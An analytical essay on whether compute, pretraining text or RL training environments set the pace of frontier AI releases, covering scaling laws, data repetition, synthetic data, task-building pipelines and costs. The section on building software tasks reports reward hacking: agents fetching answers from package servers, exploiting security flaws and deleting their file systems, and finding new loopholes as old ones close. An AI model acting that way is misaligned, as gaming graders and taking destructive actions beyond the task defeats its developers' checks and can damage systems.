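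Progress would continue if compute grew more slowly. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, chips would improve, and developers could train new models on the compute they had. But the timing of releases would change. With algorithms held constant, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the ideal training run from about 9 months to 13. After a certain point, one developer could get more chips only if another got fewer, so a large company could lose ground to a rival even while its own compute was increasing.

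### Kaplan's figure for training compute

The main objection to the compute view came from inside Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal to use that measure as a basis for slowing down. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, because algorithms were improving so fast. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms rather than simply from more compute (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude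 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

This seriously weakens the simple version of the argument, in which each better model needs a bigger cluster. Grok 3 had passed 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, and a year later Anthropic was advancing the frontier with less. By the same arithmetic as for Mythos, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about half a percent of Anthropic's yearly capacity at the end of 2025, or one percent if the chips ran at a slower, more precise setting. The company could have made most of these runs many times larger. It must have had reasons not to, such as the cost of serving a bigger model or better uses for the chips.

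The figure also shows that outsiders had been guessing too high. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about model sizes on LessWrong, had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov halved an earlier guess of how many chips Anthropic had needed, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold yearly growth in training compute has a similar weakness because it relies on limited data for closed models after early 2025.

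Kaplan said "most", however, and the exceptions may be the models that matter here. Nesov points out that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could still have used more. Nesov also guesses that the algorithmic improvements of 2026 tripled what each unit of compute could do. If the first Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, matching it with the new methods would still take 10²⁶, and beating it would take more. The figure also may not apply to other companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. Even if Astra's 100,000 or more GPUs were H100s running at 30 percent of their top speed, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six weeks.

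McCandlish reportedly clarified that the totals include RL, so pretraining and RL together came to less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of these models. A huge RL run that Anthropic left out therefore can't explain the low figure. Kaplan nevertheless said that RL, experiments and synthetic data still need enormous amounts of compute. Both statements can be true if much of the RL compute goes into testing environments and training methods, or into runs that never become products. The upper limit on the total doesn't show how much RL each model received, or whether more would have helped.

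The figure counts only the runs that produced the released models and leaves out experiments. The better algorithms came out of research, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for that research. If he is right, the chips that Anthropic didn't use for larger final runs may have been more useful in the thousands of trials that made small runs sufficient. This version of the compute view is stronger than the one about clusters but harder to test, because we would need to know whether Anthropic would have found those algorithms more slowly with fewer chips. The low training total is equally consistent with good ideas and experiments that needed little compute.

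Chips alone aren't enough to put a company in the lead. xAI had one of the largest clusters in the world, but its models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, was also behind in coding agents by the following spring. But Anthropic was short of chips, or it wouldn't have agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. It may have wanted them more for its customers than for its researchers, though, because its service was failing under the load.

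## The case that pretraining data sets the pace

More chips make a better base model only if there is enough good text to train it on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. On this view, each generation of models needs either more text than people have written or a better way of learning from the same text, and the pace of releases depends on how quickly developers find one or the other. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that data is the limit in the long run because developers can always add chips or train for longer.

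Some kinds of text are getting scarce, but the published numbers don't support the view of some prominent people that AI companies have already reached the limit of available data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) quotes a remark attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the industry had reached "peak data". Musk said in January 2025 that AI companies had used up basically all of human knowledge the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*.

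### How much text a model needs

The usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to a large set of training runs in 2022. It predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the unavoidable loss from unpredictable text. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. If D stops growing, the third term stays the same however large the model gets. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that a developer with a fixed stock of text could still gain as much from larger models as from a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

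Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, and the law implies that a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(C/0.3).

Four times as much compute calls for twice as much text. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁷ needs about 58 trillion. Many developers use more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to serve. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of only 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens.

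### A forecast of when text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024) is the best-known forecast. The first version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of a good dataset had to be books, scientific papers and other edited writing. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train models even better, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 2024 version gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80 percent chance of it falling between 2026 and 2032.

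The newer estimate starts from Google's index, which holds perhaps 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues think 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly multiplies its effective size by three to five. Taking a fifth of the median and multiplying by three gives about 300 trillion tokens, the effective stock that Epoch AI reports. The largest datasets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion.

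On that trend, the largest datasets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but those that developers have described are much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 13.7 trillion unique tokens, some of which the developers repeated to reach 23.8 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, about 70 percent of it from Nvidia's public datasets, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion, including synthetic text. OpenAI says only that Astra's text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, so the actual figure could be several times larger.

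Datasets may have grown slowly because good text was running short, or because developers lacked the chips to use more of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to chips and economics. It cites an estimate that OpenAI then had around 500,000 GPUs, when a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000. It also reports that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits this account, since at 20 tokens per parameter such runs need no more than 18 trillion tokens. But Anthropic may have kept its runs small partly because it lacked the text for bigger ones.

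Beam's data gives a better idea of what is scarce. On average, its developers trained it on their code 2.3 times and their science and mathematics text 2.1 times, but used only about 70 percent as many multilingual tokens as they had. They had text to spare, but not enough technical text to fill 59 percent of the training mix without repeating it.

### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition by training more than 400 models. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went over 44 billion tokens four times. It finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. From such runs they derived a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

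effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes mean three repeats, so the bracket is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7.

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

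Four passes over the same text waste about 7 percent of the training, and forty waste 63 percent. If compute grows fourfold and the need for text doubles each year, going from one pass to four would meet the growth in demand for text for just under two years. Even unlimited repetition would meet it for only four years. For Beam's code, the formula gives a loss from repetition of less than 3 percent.

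The formula is too generous to heavy repetition because it leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this, having seen the loss rise partway through some runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. Its simplest form is

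penalty = P × R × N/U,

where P is another fitted constant. Each repeat does more damage to a model that is large for the amount of unique text it has. To test their approach, they took 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, then trained the model that each law recommended. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, called for 700 million parameters and ten passes. The 2023 formula called for 950 million and seven, and a fuller version of the new law called for 2.2 billion and three. The last model did best, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 for the 2023 formula and 20.4 for Chinchilla.

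This penalty is probably small for a frontier developer that makes only a few passes over its data. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters for every unique token. A hypothetical trillion-parameter model trained on Beam's text would have about 0.07 parameters per unique token. If the simple penalty still holds at that size, each repeat would raise the larger model's loss by about a sixtieth as much as it raised the smaller model's.

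### Learning more from the same text

Developers can also change the training so that the model memorises less. The standard tool is weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get if compute were unlimited. With ordinary settings, the best loss they reached was 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as they enlarged the model, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then used ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, and this lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

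They calculate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure, which assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble also takes more compute to serve because every model in it has to run. To avoid this, they had an ensemble of eight generate text and trained a single small model on that text together with the original. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a larger ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion.

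Other methods add less once weight decay is strong. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes memorised passages less useful. They estimate that this helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. They also re-examined diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed much better at learning from scarce data. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the standard model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the reported advantage had come from poor tuning of the standard model.

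These experiments tested conditions far more extreme than any frontier developers face today. Many of the models had more parameters than unique training tokens, so they overfit heavily. A developer that trains on its text twice would see much less overfitting, and might gain almost nothing from stronger weight decay. The methods look more useful for subjects with little text. Kim and colleagues tried them on a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens.

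### Having models rewrite the text

Developers can use existing models to produce more training text, called synthetic data, either by rewriting web pages (for example, as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers) or by writing new material from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared the two approaches by training over 1,000 models. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on newly written textbooks alone was worse. However, the web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning that frontier developers already do. Synthetic data also appeared to help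 larger models less.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested the company's own rewritten data. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of a mix containing this data to match 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, and 66 billion to match 180 billion tokens of a mix containing Nvidia's synthetic data. The lead over Nvidia's data in benchmark accuracy was 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion, so it didn't clearly shrink as models grew.

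For a developer that has run short of text, the alternative to rewriting it is repeating it. Yu and Xiong used RL to train a model to rewrite pages, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model in training could still learn from. When they gave their models a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla law recommends, rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as repetition. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. Rewriting every page 32 times was worth 1.48 times as much text, and turning each page into one long document by inserting explanations between its parts was worth 1.80 times as much.

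In the second experiment, the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the test, and some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten pages. The paper argues that this doesn't explain the whole gain. The possible leak still matters at the frontier, because a company that uses its best model to write data for the next one has no model trained on more text to use instead.

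Some synthetic data doesn't help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested training models first on abstract patterns that a program can produce without limit, such as correctly nested brackets. Earlier papers had reported that this made models better at learning language afterwards. With total compute held equal, this approach never beat training only on ordinary text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. One of the earlier gains disappeared when the network's weights had better starting values.

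Another worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarer parts of human language. Kang and colleagues saw no signs of it after one round of training on rewritten pages, but did see some with newly written textbooks.

Most of these tests were tiny compared with a frontier run:

| Method | Tested by | Largest model (parameters) | Largest amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
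| Repetition | Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 900 billion tokens, with repeats |
| Weight decay and ensembles | Kim and colleagues (2025) | 1.4 billion each | 1.6 billion unique tokens |
| Ensemble of ten | qlabs.sh | 1.8 billion each | 100 million unique tokens |
| Hidden tokens | Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million unique tokens |
| Rewriting with a trained model | Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | 4 billion unique tokens |
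| Many rewrites of each page | Kim and colleagues (2026) | 300 million | 200 million unique tokens |
| One-third rewritten pages | Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | 200 billion tokens |
| Varied rewriting | *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens |

Beam's developers had more than 8,000 times as much unique text as the largest of the 2025 ensemble experiments used. At the frontier, there is stronger evidence for rewriting text than for ensembling. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all reported using rewritten text heavily or gaining from it. It remains unclear how much rewriting adds to a full frontier training run.

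### Private text, images and video

A lot of human writing isn't on the open web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole internet, including what search engines can't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times their estimate for the indexed web. Epoch AI doubts that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them. Developers do get smaller collections, such as the private material that partners supplied for Astra. The A.X K2 team also uses an image-reading model to recover text from PDFs. These collections may be worth more than their size suggests, but developers rarely publish comparisons of models trained with and without them.

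Governments can also add to the supply of data. Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) links China's effort to a wider strategy of bringing AI into the country's industries.

Images and video are more plentiful than text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. At the same rate, the minimum amounts that OpenAI disclosed for Astra, a million hours of video and a billion images, come to about 108 billion and 30 billion tokens. Together they equal little more than 1 percent of 10 trillion tokens of text. The real amounts could be much larger, but it isn't clear how much training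 on video helps a model to write or program.

Code has worked better as a substitute for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text of models with 4.2 billion parameters increased the effective amount of training data up to twofold, even on tests of ordinary language. But code is now one of the scarce kinds of text.

### How a data shortage would delay a release

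A developer short of text would first lose time preparing data. Its staff would need longer to find, license and filter text, and would have to test mixtures of fresh, repeated and synthetic text. Lovelace et al. and Xu et al. both found that too little unique text does more damage to larger models, so small trial models are a poor guide and the team would need larger trials. If it still got the mixture wrong, the loss might start to rise only after weeks of training, and the team would have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and change the data.

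In the hypothetical schedule with a new model every 4 months, an extra month of data preparation would delay the first release by a month but leave the gap between releases unchanged. If data preparation took 6 months instead of 3, the gap would grow to 6 months, and more pretraining chips wouldn't shorten it.

Writing the synthetic text would take few of those chips. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations for each token it writes, so 5 trillion tokens take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ run. Even if the chips ran ten times less efficiently than in training, writing the text would take less than 1 percent of the run's chip time. A model that small is probably good enough, since neither Kang and colleagues nor DatologyAI found much benefit from larger ones. Finding a recipe that works would probably take far more compute than using it to write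 the text.

A developer could test whether it is short of data or chips by training two variations of a run that repeats its text. One would replace the repeats with fresh text of the same quality, and the other would keep the text but double the compute. If the fresh text lowered the loss more, data would be the bottleneck, and if the extra compute lowered it more, chips would be. If neither helped much but a new training method did, the developer would be short of ideas. Outsiders can't identify the bottleneck from the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because fresh text, more chips and better methods would all lower the loss.

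Outsiders can at least estimate roughly how much training compute it would take for text to start running short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with only Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens could supply a 10²⁷ FLOP run, the estimated size of Mythos, with between four and five passes over the data and little loss from the repetition. A 10²⁸ FLOP run would need the equivalent of 183 trillion fresh tokens. By the 2023 formula, that would take about 27 passes and waste half of the training, and overfitting would probably make the result worse. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP in about 17 months. A leading developer probably has more text than Beam's team, but it would need about three times as much to put off the shortage by another 17 months.

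## The case that training environments set the pace

A developer that runs short of text can have a model rewrite the text it has, but reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks, and no public archive of them existed when developers first wanted them. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that pretraining could draw on the entire internet, while people have to construct most RL tasks from scratch. On this view, a developer with plenty of chips and a good base model still has to wait for graders it can trust and varied tasks at a difficulty the model can learn from, and without them it wastes much of its RL compute. The AI researcher Kevin Lu, whom Barber and Denain cite, considers building environments on a larger scale one of the main challenges for further progress.

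According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone for 18 months, because it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* makes the same point about two later models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, which share base models with their predecessors. Neither example separates the effect of new tasks from that of the extra compute developers used on them.

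New tasks matter most for derived releases, because these skip pretraining. If each release needs a new batch of tasks and each batch takes five months to build, building tasks can become the longest stage and determine the time between releases.

### How builders make a software task

Many software tasks start as pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared code repository. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline called SWE-rebench, and they expect frontier developers to use something similar. SWE-rebench looks for pull requests that fixed a described problem and added or changed a test. For each one, it copies the repository as it stood before the fix. A language model then reads the setup files to work out what software to install. Finally, the pipeline builds the project in a container, an isolated space that prevents the model from damaging anything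 outside it.

The pipeline runs the tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and no test that passed before may break. The problem description becomes the prompt, and the tests become the grader. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, a yield of less than 5 percent. Because so little public code is suitable, private code has become valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their repositories.

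These checks show that the known fix works, but a solver might not be able to find it from the prompt alone. For instance, the tests might require a function name that isn't in the description. A builder can therefore ask for a blind solve, in which someone who hasn't seen the answer attempts the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that this is needed when the model never succeeds, because the task could be either hard or impossible.

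Next the builder looks for reward hacking, which can go beyond looking up the fix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes agents that got answers from software package servers and exploited recently disclosed security flaws. Some agents deleted the file system they were working in. When a builder closes one loophole, the model may find another, so a task usually goes through many rounds of repair.

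The hardest tasks need the most reliable graders, because a small flaw that is nearly harmless in an easy task teaches the model to cheat in a hard one. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1 percent of its attempts. If it also solves the task honestly half the time, cheats make up only about 2 percent of the attempts that training rewards. If it solves the task honestly 2 percent of the time, they make up a third.

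Careful human review doesn't catch every fault. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs that people had reviewed by hand. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using it, and that an audit of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4 percent. The rest of the benchmark may be better, but a developer that trained on tasks like the audited ones would waste a lot of compute.

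### Why difficulty matters

Many developers use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several rollouts of the same task. In its simplest form, training subtracts the group's average score from the score of each rollout:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, n is the number of rollouts, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. If two of eight rollouts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The two successes each have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures each have −0.25, so training makes the successful behaviour more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

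Let p be the chance that a single rollout succeeds. The chance that all n succeed is pⁿ, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a useful, mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | With 64 rollouts | With 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 92% |

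Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 to 3 percent of the time. If a developer runs 64 rollouts on each task, then even at a 2 percent success rate, all 64 will fail about 27 percent of the time and give the model nothing to learn from. Running more rollouts helps but costs more. The interviewees also wanted tasks of varying difficulty, since a task that the model always fails today may become learnable once it has mastered easier ones.

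One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. A good reason to do so is that the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on the task, and the same chips could be used to train it on something harder. The formula doesn't explain the cutoff, because a group of attempts is as likely to contain both passes and failures at 70 percent as at 30.

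Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Suppose that the odds of passing a task double every month. A task with a pass rate of 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, reaches 70 percent in just under seven months. If a developer replaces tasks at that point, keeping 10,000 in use, with their ages spread evenly, requires nearly 1,500 new ones every month. The replacements must also be harder, which probably makes them slower to build.

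Some builders find that tasks become too easy faster than that. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. In Shao's *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (2026), Jerry Wu, whose startup Halluminate simulates financial work, estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep pushing frontier models. The added complexity can come from longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files.

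Doubling at that rate means growing 2.8 to 4 times a year. If the labour needed to build an environment rose in step with its complexity, it would grow almost as fast as the leading developers' computing power has. Wu sells environments and so has a reason to stress this point, but the company's benchmark suggests that hard financial tasks can still be found. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51 percent on 88 tasks based on company acquisitions. One task included 160 files and 21 emails, and the agent had to notice which instructions later messages had replaced.

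### What 10,000 tasks cost

Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 per task dates from January 2026, though a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The estimate of $2,400 in compute per task comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), an essay published by the environment builder Mechanize. They had seen rollouts of about 100,000 tokens on frontier tasks in mid-2025 and expected 500,000 a year later. At $15 per million tokens, the customer price for xAI's Grok 4 output at the time, a 500,000-token rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

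| Cost of 10,000 tasks | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compute for five runs | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $26 million | $44 million |

If a quarter of these tasks were faulty, the developer would waste $6 million of compute. Avoiding that loss would justify paying up to $600 more per task, even before counting any harm the faulty tasks did to the model. Erdil and colleagues therefore argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer that spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of its money. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on cheap, automatically generated ones. By January, prices had reached only the low end of that forecast.

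The compute estimate may be too high. Developers pay less for their own chips than customers pay for a model's output, although Erdil and colleagues reply that a developer could have sold the same capacity. If the real cost were a third of the price, the compute for each task would be $800. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated this compute at roughly $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Mechanize's figure of $480 for one run falls within that range, but at the bottom of the range the compute saved would hardly justify a $2,000 task.

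Prices for the environments themselves vary even more. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices of around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack, the office messaging service. Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks. If builders wrote 300, the environment would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a licence that lets the seller supply other developers.

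A frontier developer could use far more than 10,000 tasks. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations to generate a token and another 600 billion to train on it. With 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, 10,000 tasks produce 320 billion tokens and use about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A developer spending a tenth of such a run on RL would need about 390,000 tasks if it used each for a single group of rollouts. Those tasks would cost between $78 million and $780 million, or less if the developer used each one several times.

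By that measure, Anthropic's reported spending plans don't look extravagant. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

### Why money doesn't quickly buy more good tasks

A billion dollars for environments is small compared with the cost of chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. A company with that budget could add $1 billion for environments by shifting about 5 percent of it. If developers could reliably buy good tasks, any leading developer that ran short would soon buy more, and something else would become the bottleneck. The case that environments set the pace therefore depends on extra spending being slow to produce more tasks of the right quality.

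Most interviewees thought building training environments was slow. They said finding experts was relatively easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may have a language model do the work, so a developer that wants human expertise pays for something it could have produced itself. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required. Builders also often use AI to make copies of websites hastily, leaving in enough bugs to make them useless.

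Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes how data orders can go wrong in China. An order worth 5 million yuan, about $740,000, may pass through several subcontractors until the price falls to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Some sellers prepare the first 5 percent of the data carefully and pad out the rest. Buyers respond by testing whether each supplier's data improves a model and permanently dropping suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests take computing power and researchers' time, so a developer with few chips to spare is also slower to find out which tasks are worth buying.

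The industry grew quickly in 2026 anyway. The largest published figures are for Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write tasks and judge models' work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than a year earlier, with about 91 percent coming from companies that build foundation models. Not all of this money paid for RL environments, but in July Mercor announced it was buying the environment builder Deeptune. At Scale AI, another data company, nearly half of new data-training projects involved environments by February, according to Shao. Halluminate was earning tens of millions of dollars a year with nine employees.

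According to Dagens PS, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers want three to four times as much work as the company can supply, even though its network includes more than 100,000 people. A shortage that large should push up prices. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but it still paid contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue. Either the contractors received most of any price increase or the shortage was milder than Foody described.

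### Tasks from people's everyday work

Developers can also learn from people who use their products. Kourabi and Patel credit user data with helping the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a frontier developer's resources. DeepSeek asks employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they wish, to share their sessions and any failures. Its engineers then build imitations of the tools involved and have the model practise the situations where it failed.

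Google has more such material than almost anyone, since it owns widely used programs for documents, spreadsheets and email. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train on it eventually, and thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle than technology. Companies without popular products have to buy records of other people's work. Huxiu reports Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of user behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complicated job. These prices fall largely within the range Barber and Denain heard for finished tasks.

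Turning a record of someone's work into a task takes more work. The record shows one way of doing a job, but the model has to be able to attempt the job many times from the same starting point. Someone must restore the files and accounts to their earlier state, remove clues to the answer and write a grader that also accepts other good solutions. Product use gives a developer realistic problems and shows where its model is weak, but it does much less to reduce the work of checking solutions.

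### Models that build tasks

The strongest challenge to the environment view is that models can now do much of the building. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier DeepSeek model, gives unusually precise counts of the tasks used to train it as an agent:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real tools | written by models |
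| Software | 24,667 | real tools | taken from existing sources |
| Mathematics, logic and data work with code | 5,908 | real tools | taken from existing sources |
| General office and planning tasks | 4,417 | built by a model | written by models |

For the general tasks, DeepSeek gave an agent a category such as travel planning. The agent collected data, wrote tools for searching it and proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder step by step, rewriting the solution and the checker each time. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the spending limits depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check one. DeepSeek then ran RL on the tasks and kept only those that its model passed at least once in 100 attempts, which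 left 1,827 environments.

These tasks were hard enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model used to build them, solved 12 percent on its first attempt, and the best outside model, GPT-5, solved 62 percent. DeepSeek also found that RL on the general tasks alone substantially improved the model's results on three separate tests of tool use. RL on search and coding tasks hadn't improved results on those tests. The comparison involves two different models, but it supports the idea that a developer can't make up for a missing kind of task by adding more of the kinds it already has.

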